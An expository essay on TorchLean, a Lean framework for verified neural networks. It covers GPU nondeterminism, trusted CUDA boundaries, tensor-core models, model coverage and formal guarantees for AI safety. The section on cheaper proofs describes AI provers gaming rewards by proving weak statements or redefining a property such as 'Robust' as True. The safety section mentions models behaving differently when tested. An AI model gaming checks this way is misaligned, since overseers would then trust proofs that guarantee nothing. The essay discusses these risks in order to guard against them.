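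Other routines fix the order of the sums, so repeated runs on identical data give identical bits. But the order can still depend on how many inputs the card handles at once. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B, set to always choose the most likely next token, and got 80 different completions. Servers group requests into batches whose size varies with the load, and this changes the order of the sums. When He and colleagues used routines that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26.

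Reproducible answers make testing much easier, since any difference then points to a real change in the software or its inputs, but reproducibility doesn't establish that the answers match a Lean definition. According to TorchLean's *GPU and CUDA Boundaries*, the May code had fast reductions that could vary between runs and slower ones that repeated exactly. To transfer a theorem about a sum, the routine must also add in the same order as the Lean specification, which adds from left to right. Even a routine that repeats exactly doesn't meet this requirement if it uses a different order.

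PyTorch's own compiler, `torch.compile`, also doesn't reproduce ordinary PyTorch bit for bit (ezyang, 2025). It can change the order of sums or choose another routine for matrix multiplication. When it merges 16-bit operations, it also leaves out intermediate conversions back to 16 bits. For example, $(256+1)-256$ in bfloat16 gives 0, because the sum is rounded to 256 before the subtraction. If the merged routine keeps the sum in binary32, the result is 1. The merged version is more accurate here, but a theorem about the version that rounds after each operation doesn't apply to it.

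### LibTorch and TorchLean's own GPU routines

The May version of TorchLean used its own GPU routines and called NVIDIA's libraries for matrix products and Fourier transforms, with a separate contract for each family of operations. If the GPU's basic operations return the same bits as the bit-level model, Lean can reuse that model's error bounds. Elementwise operations need little more than this. For a matrix product, the two must also match in order of addition, use of fused operations and matrix layout in memory. TorchLean stores matrices row by row, and NVIDIA's library reads them column by column, so a mistake in handling the layout would transpose the data.

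None of these contracts came with a proof that the compiled routine satisfies it. The developers compared GPU results with CPU versions and small reference cases. They also compared gradients with finite differences, which estimate a slope by changing an input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. TorchLean's *CUDA native source map* lists what users had to trust, including the compiler, the hardware, NVIDIA's libraries and the interface between Lean and C. No proof layer covered tensor cores, mixed precision or multiple GPUs working together.

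According to TorchLean's *Trusted CUDA Runtime Boundary*, the module adds only one axiom to Lean's logic, which is that the type of GPU buffers has at least one member. The axiom is not about arithmetic, so a faulty GPU routine can produce wrong numbers but can't make Lean accept a false theorem.

In the November code, Lean still runs the backward sweep, but on a GPU, LibTorch computes the values and each operation's local gradient, according to the TorchLean README. The backward rules with derivative certificates run only on the CPU. GPU training therefore depends on the assumption that LibTorch's gradient for each operation agrees with the proved rule, up to rounding.

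I would expect this change to make ordinary errors less likely, since so many people use LibTorch's routines every day.

 

The cost is a much larger body of trusted code, which no single reader could audit.

### An equality that holds by definition

The May paper includes a theorem that FlashAttention equals ordinary attention. In the paper's schematic listing, the definition of FlashAttention takes a record of tile sizes, ignores it and returns ordinary attention. The proof is `rfl`, which Lean's kernel checks by confirming that the two sides are the same after unfolding the definitions.

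The theorem is useful for rewriting graphs because it lets a program replace the separate steps of attention with a single fused entry, provided both versions use the same mask and scale. Theorems about ordinary attention then apply to the fused entry. But the theorem does not cover any method of computing attention in tiles, so it would still hold if the GPU routine returned only zeros.

A theorem about the tiled method would have to include its updates. After $k$ scores, the running denominator and the running weighted sum should be

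$$\ell_k=\sum_{i\le k}e^{s_i-m_k},\qquad o_k=\sum_{i\le k}e^{s_i-m_k}\,v_i ,$$

where $m_k$ is the largest score so far. When a new score changes the maximum to $m_{k+1}$, multiplying both sums by $e^{m_k-m_{k+1}}$ replaces $m_k$ with $m_{k+1}$ in every term, and adding the new term completes the step. By induction, $o_k/\ell_k$ at the end is exactly the softmax average.

TorchLean's guide lists further equalities for a tiled "online softmax" and for a version named after the CUDA loop. These equalities have real content if their definitions carry out the updates, so it is worth reading the definitions before relying on them. Even then, they would apply only to exact arithmetic, whereas the November theorem on online softmax bounds the rounding error. The May evidence for the GPU routine itself is a test that compares attention and its gradients on the CPU and the GPU.

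### Models of tensor cores

Most large matrix products now run on tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers and add several products at once. IEEE 754 doesn't specify how they should round, and manufacturers publish few details.

There may be no order of ordinary floating-point additions that reproduces the results of these units. Suppose a simplified unit lines up all the terms with the largest one, keeps 24 bits, drops the rest and then adds. For $2^{24}$, 1 and 3, the last bit it keeps is worth 2, so the 1 becomes 0, the 3 becomes 2, and the total is $2^{24}+2$. Binary32 addition gives the exact sum, $2^{24}+4$, in every order.

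*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal model of the tensor cores in three generations of NVIDIA cards. Valpey and colleagues used a solver to find inputs for which the generations produce different results. They also analysed two methods for recovering 32-bit accuracy from 16-bit tensor cores, and found that the newer one, though designed to be more accurate, is less accurate for some inputs.

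*MMA-Sim* (2025) covers ten architectures, eight from NVIDIA and two from AMD. Its developers worked out the arithmetic from targeted and random tests, and their simulator matched the hardware bit for bit in large-scale comparisons.

A Lean definition of this kind would give TorchLean's contracts a realistic model of the chip to refer to. The evidence that the model matches the chip would still come from tests run on the chip.

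### Proofs about GPU code

The GPU routine's source code also lies between the graph and the chip, and a proof can cover it. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (2025) presents VOLTA, which checks whether two GPU routines, such as an optimised one and a simple one, compute the same function. It handles matrix products, convolutions and several forms of attention. *ProofWright* (2025) applies automated verification to routines written by language models. It proved memory and thread safety for 74% of the generated routines on the first level of a standard benchmark. This means that those routines don't read the wrong memory or let threads interfere with each other, but they could still compute the wrong formula. ProofWright also proved that a class of elementwise routines gives correct results.

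TorchLean's November code lets a user write a calculation as a Lean function and run it on either the processor or a graphics card. According to the TorchLean README, Lean checks that a program with bounded loops corresponds to its recursive equations, and the program's compiled gradients have proofs over the real numbers. Another part of the code runs recursive functions over trees one level at a time, and a proof shows that this gives the same answer as the original recursion. The proofs do not cover NVIDIA's compiler, which then translates the resulting code into instructions for the card.

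### The two compilers behind lean4-mlir

lean4-mlir's proofs stop at the Lean data structure for a training step, before the printer and the compiler. Koonce lists three things that remain trusted in *Lean 4 → MLIR → GPU*: the step from real numbers to binary32, the printing of each operation, and the compiler with its runtime.

A printer that wrote $b-a$ for $a-b$ would ruin training without invalidating any theorem. Koonce looks for such mistakes by comparing gradients with a separate version of the network in JAX, a test that would expose swapped operands on almost any input. The Lean version is compiled with IREE, while the project's normal training runs use Google's XLA. A fault in one compiler is unlikely to produce the same wrong numbers in the other, so agreement is better evidence than it would be if both versions used the same compiler.

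The comparison is less likely to catch mistakes in a network's design. Koonce ported the ImageNet code from the JAX version, so an error in that version could appear in both. Koonce also checks these networks against the versions in timm and torchvision, two widely used collections of image models.

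## Coverage, cost and use of the current software

An engineer can try TorchLean on an ordinary laptop. The November 2026 TorchLean README points to instructions for Linux, macOS and Windows, and its first example trains a two-layer network for ten steps on the CPU. After training, the user can request bounds around a chosen input with one more line of code. How far those bounds can be trusted depends on the type of network, because TorchLean runs many more kinds of model than its theorems cover.

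### Which models run and which have theorems

The May 2026 code included small demonstrations of most well-known architectures, which TorchLean's *Model Zoo Deep Dive* and TorchLean's *Modern Models and Training* describe. The last column gives some of what Lean had proved about each family by then:

| Model family | Demonstration | Proved in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | Fuel use of cars | Gradients away from kinks; interval bounds on outputs |
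| ResNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | Standard layouts are well formed |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 photographs | Standard layouts are well formed |
| GPT-style language model | Shakespeare, short stories | Gradients of attention without a causal mask |
| Recurrent network | Text, household power use | Gradients for one step of a simple network |
| Mamba | Shakespeare | Later tokens don't affect earlier outputs |
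| Fourier neural operator | Burgers' equation | No gradient theorem for the full model |
| Diffusion model | Image denoising | Distribution of the added noise; stability of a sampling step |
| Variational autoencoder | Reconstruction | Identities for the training objective |
| Reinforcement learning | Balancing a pole, crossing a grid | Exact value updates bring estimates closer together |

Mamba is a sequence model that carries a state forward instead of using attention. A Fourier neural operator learns to map one function to another. Here it maps a fluid's starting state to a later one.

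The demonstrations are very small. The suggested commands for ResNet and the vision transformer use 20 images and a single training step, and the `gpt2` command trains a small new model, not OpenAI's. According to TorchLean, a successful run shows that the code builds, the chosen path executes, and the loss and optimiser are connected. The loss usually falls too. The May release log (TorchLean, 2026) records that longer GPU runs had exposed memory problems. The developers tested the fixes with up to 50,000 steps on a fully connected network, 2,000 on a convolutional one and 100 on a GPT-style model.

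The theorems in the last column are true and often useful, but most of them say little about a trained model. TorchLean's *Generative Models and ML Theory* lists stability results for diffusion samplers, for example. A diffusion model turns noise into an image in many small steps. If the function it follows has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, one step of size $h$ multiplies the distance between two samples by at most $1+hL$. With $L=3$, fifty steps of 0.02 can multiply it by at most

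$$1.06^{50}\approx18 .$$

This holds for both random and trained weights with the same $L$, so it doesn't show whether the images are good. Similarly, the reinforcement learning theorem covers an exact update to a table of values, while the pole-balancing demonstration adjusts a neural network by gradient descent.

No family of networks has an end-to-end guarantee, in the sense of a theorem that reaches from the model's code to the output of a physical machine. Fully connected networks come closest. For these, TorchLean's theorems connect the program to its graph and the graph to interval bounds over the real numbers, although the two steps use slightly different definitions of what a graph computes. A further theorem accounts for rounding in two-layer ReLU networks, but the processor's correct behavior is still assumed.

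### Five steps to add an operation

Covering another family usually means adding operations. George and colleagues set out five steps in the May paper. Squared ReLU, $f(x)=\max(0,x)^2$, which some language models use, is a good example because each step is short:

1. **Define it.** The programmer writes $f$ as a function on tensors and states that the output has the input's shape. Logarithms and division would also need a precondition, or a safe variant that avoids the bad inputs.
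2. **Add it to the graph language.** The operation gets a name and a rule for its input and output shapes, so that the other tools recognise it.
3. **Prove its gradient rule.** The backward rule is $2\max(0,x)\,s$. It holds even at zero, because $f(h)\le h^2$ makes the slope there 0. Building the same function from the existing ReLU and square would give a theorem that excludes $x=0$.
4. **Supply bounds.** Since $f$ never decreases, IBP can apply it to both ends of an interval. CROWN needs a line above and a line below. On $[-1,2]$, these can be $\tfrac43(x+1)$ and $2x-1$, because $f$ is convex and so stays below its chords and above its tangents.
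5. **Choose the arithmetic.** If the input is off by at most $\varepsilon$, the output inherits an error of at most $\varepsilon\,(2\max(0,x)+\varepsilon)$, plus the rounding of the multiplication. In binary32 the square overflows once $x$ passes about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

After step 3, the general theorem about backpropagation covers every graph that uses the operation, which is the main reason to expect the design to save work. But an operation can run without a gradient theorem or tight bounds, and several did in the May code, including max-pooling. An operation that has to run on a GPU also needs a GPU routine and tests.

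Squared ReLU is an easy case. Softmax and layer normalization took much more work in step 3, and the main IBP theorem in May did not cover either. In the November code, the `op_deriv` and `roundoff` tactics automate much of steps 3 and 5. The README does not describe a similar tactic for step 4, so new bound rules probably still take manual work.

### SciLean and TensorLib

Two other Lean libraries overlap with TorchLean. SciLean is a scientific computing library with arrays and automatic differentiation. It differentiates Lean functions by rewriting them, which suits someone who wants the derivative of a physical simulation and doesn't need a computation graph. Its developers have described it as an early proof of concept.

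TensorLib is narrower. Its goal is to be a verified library of tensor operations, and George and colleagues said in May that it was under active development. An engineer could build on either library, but TorchLean is the obvious choice of the three for robustness bounds or certificate checking.

TorchLean isn't stable software either. The four numbered releases that Reservoir (2026) lists between May and July each use a different version of Lean, from 4.29 to 4.32, and the November code has a new structure. The installation line in the README installs from the project's main branch. Anyone who relies on a theorem should record the exact commit, because the theorem's name or hypotheses may change in the next one.

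### Use outside the authoring groups

There is little public evidence of who uses TorchLean beyond its developers. One outside repository on GitHub closely follows the paper's outline, with files for differential equations, Lyapunov functions and the verification competition. Its download command still contains the placeholder `<your-username>`, so it looks more like a reconstruction of the paper than a project with users. Koonce's lean4-mlir addresses some of the same problems with separate code.

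Independent criticism is similarly scarce. The paper is in the programme of a major conference, but conference reviewers rarely audit a code base of this size. Most grounds for questioning TorchLean's claims come from its own documentation, which is unusually open about gaps. According to the documentation, only some of the listed features are theorems, while others are "executable infrastructure" or checked artifacts. The code had been public for only about seven months by early December 2026, so the lack of outside criticism is weak evidence about its quality. Nobody outside the project has publicly confirmed that the theorems prove what their names suggest.

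### What cheaper proofs change

Writing proofs used to take most of the effort in work like this, but AI has sharply reduced that effort. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both versions.

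The kernel checks the 17 million lines, so people only have to read the statement to believe the result. This is easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had a statement a few lines long, built on a definition of the zeta function that mathematicians had used for other theorems.

The statement that a classifier is robust is much longer. For the digit classifier, it contains 650 weights and offsets, the region, the preprocessing and a choice of arithmetic. For the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, it would contain 138 million parameters. No reader can check those by eye, so a separate program has to confirm that they match the weights on the server. A proof that is shorter or takes less computation wouldn't shorten the statement or remove the need for this check.

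Lecture notes from MIT use the term "specification risk" for the danger that a formal statement differs from what its author meant. The danger is lopsided. If a statement claims too much, it is usually false and the proof fails. The May TorchLean paper has an example in a schematic listing, which states for Lean's 64-bit `Float` that the loss over two joined lists equals the sum of the two losses. With losses of $2^{53}$ and 1 in one list and 1 in the other, adding from the right gives

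$$2^{53}+(1+1)=2^{53}+2,\qquad (2^{53}+1)+1=2^{53}.$$

The statement is true for real numbers but false for floats, so the kernel would reject any proof of the float version, whether a human or an AI wrote it. But the kernel does accept proofs of statements that claim too little, such as the equality for FlashAttention, which holds by definition.

Rewarding an AI system for accepted proofs encourages it to prove weak statements. It can also change a definition. For example, if it defines `Robust g` as `True`, Lean will accept a proof that every network is robust.

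Rares Buhai, a postdoctoral researcher, met this problem after using AI to formalise a theorem from one of his papers in a few days. In *Vibe coding safety* (Buhai, 2025), he asks Lean users how to avoid fooling himself. He had checked that the code compiled, contained no unfinished proofs and added no axioms, and he had read the two custom definitions in the main theorem. These are roughly the right checks, but they were manageable because there were only two definitions, and a theorem about a TorchLean model depends on far more.

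Tools can do part of this work. Reservoir lists SafeVerify and Comparator, which check a submitted proof against a separate statement of what it should prove. A person first writes the theorem without its proof, and the check fails if the AI proves an easier theorem instead. The person still has to make sure the original theorem states the intended property.

On VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, the best general model wrote a sound and complete specification for only about half the tasks, and a proof for under 5%. Models have since become much better at proofs. Progress on specifications is harder to measure because someone has to decide what each program was supposed to do. ProofWright proved memory safety for many AI-written GPU routines, but proved correct results only for elementwise ones. This fits the pattern, because correctness has to be defined separately for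 each program, while memory safety has the same definition for all of them.

TorchLean's developers also used coding assistants, and the project's README links to a disclosure about this. The kernel checks their proofs, so the use of assistants is no reason to doubt them. It matters more for the definitions, the C code and the tests, whose correctness the kernel can't check. Proofs that take little effort to produce could soon fill many gaps in TorchLean's coverage, such as interval bounds for convolution, but they can't establish that a graphics card follows its contract.

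### Guarantees and AI safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for giving guarantees of this kind for AI systems much more powerful than a digit classifier. It combines a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof. The guarantee can be a probability, for instance that the chance of a forbidden outcome is below one in a million. The researchers argue for this approach largely because a test covers only the situations somebody tried, and a capable system might behave differently when it recognises a test.

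Later work tries to rely less on having one correct world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) derives bounds on the probability that an action violates a specification when several theories of the world are still plausible. A system could then block actions whose bound is too high. The method still takes the specification as given.

Critics object that the properties people care about most are hard to state formally. For example, a nurse and a person in distress might ask a language model for the lethal dose of a painkiller in the same words. The nurse may need the answer, but it may harm the other person, so harmlessness cannot be defined as a function of the text alone. A second network could score answers for harm, but any theorem would then be about the score rather than the harm itself.

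Advocates can reply that this is why their framework includes a world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this moves the difficulty to building the model, because the most worrying threats involve systems, such as human biology, that nobody can model accurately enough for a proof.

The digits certificate is a useful test case for both positions. It has small versions of all three of Dalrymple's parts: the world is a box of pixel values, the specification is that the label stays the same, and the verifier is a checker in Lean. If the checker had a soundness theorem and Lean's kernel confirmed that it accepts the certificate, the result would be certain for infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot achieve.

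But the box is very small. The scikit-learn digits store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 16. If these values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 0.0625, so a change of 0.02 is less than a third of a level. Without scaling, it is an even smaller fraction. The certified region around a test image therefore contains no other image that the dataset's format can store. Shifting the digit sideways by one pixel goes far outside the region, even though the digit would look the same to a person. Looking the same to a person is the property of interest, but the box is used instead because it has a formula.

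The certificate also doesn't include a probability. It covers 318 of 360 test images, and if new images come from the same source, an estimated 85% to 91% of them, roughly, would also get a certificate. Lean can use that assumption as a hypothesis but can't confirm it, because it is a claim about the world.

The mismatch is worse for language models. A small change to the numbers that represent a sentence usually does not correspond to any other sentence, while a paraphrase with the same meaning can change those numbers a lot. A guarantee for small changes would therefore not cover most of the rewordings that people use to get around a model's safeguards.

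So the critics seem right that these guarantees fall far short of ensuring harmlessness, and making proofs easier to produce won't change that. The advocates have a stronger case where the rules are already precise. The MIT notes give the example of Cedar, Amazon's system for access permissions, which has a model and proofs in Lean. Cedar grants a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it, which is already nearly a formal specification. A speed limit for a neural controller is similar, if the model of the vehicle is good.

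*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* applies the same idea to the ordinary code around a language model and leaves the model unverified. Lean's kernel checks each certificate, and an audit permits only Lean's three standard axioms unless the certificate declares others. Certificates declare judgements by a person or a machine-learning model as a separate category of assumption. A certificate could establish, for example, that an assistant never sends an email without a recorded approval, but any claim that the approval was wise would remain an assumption.
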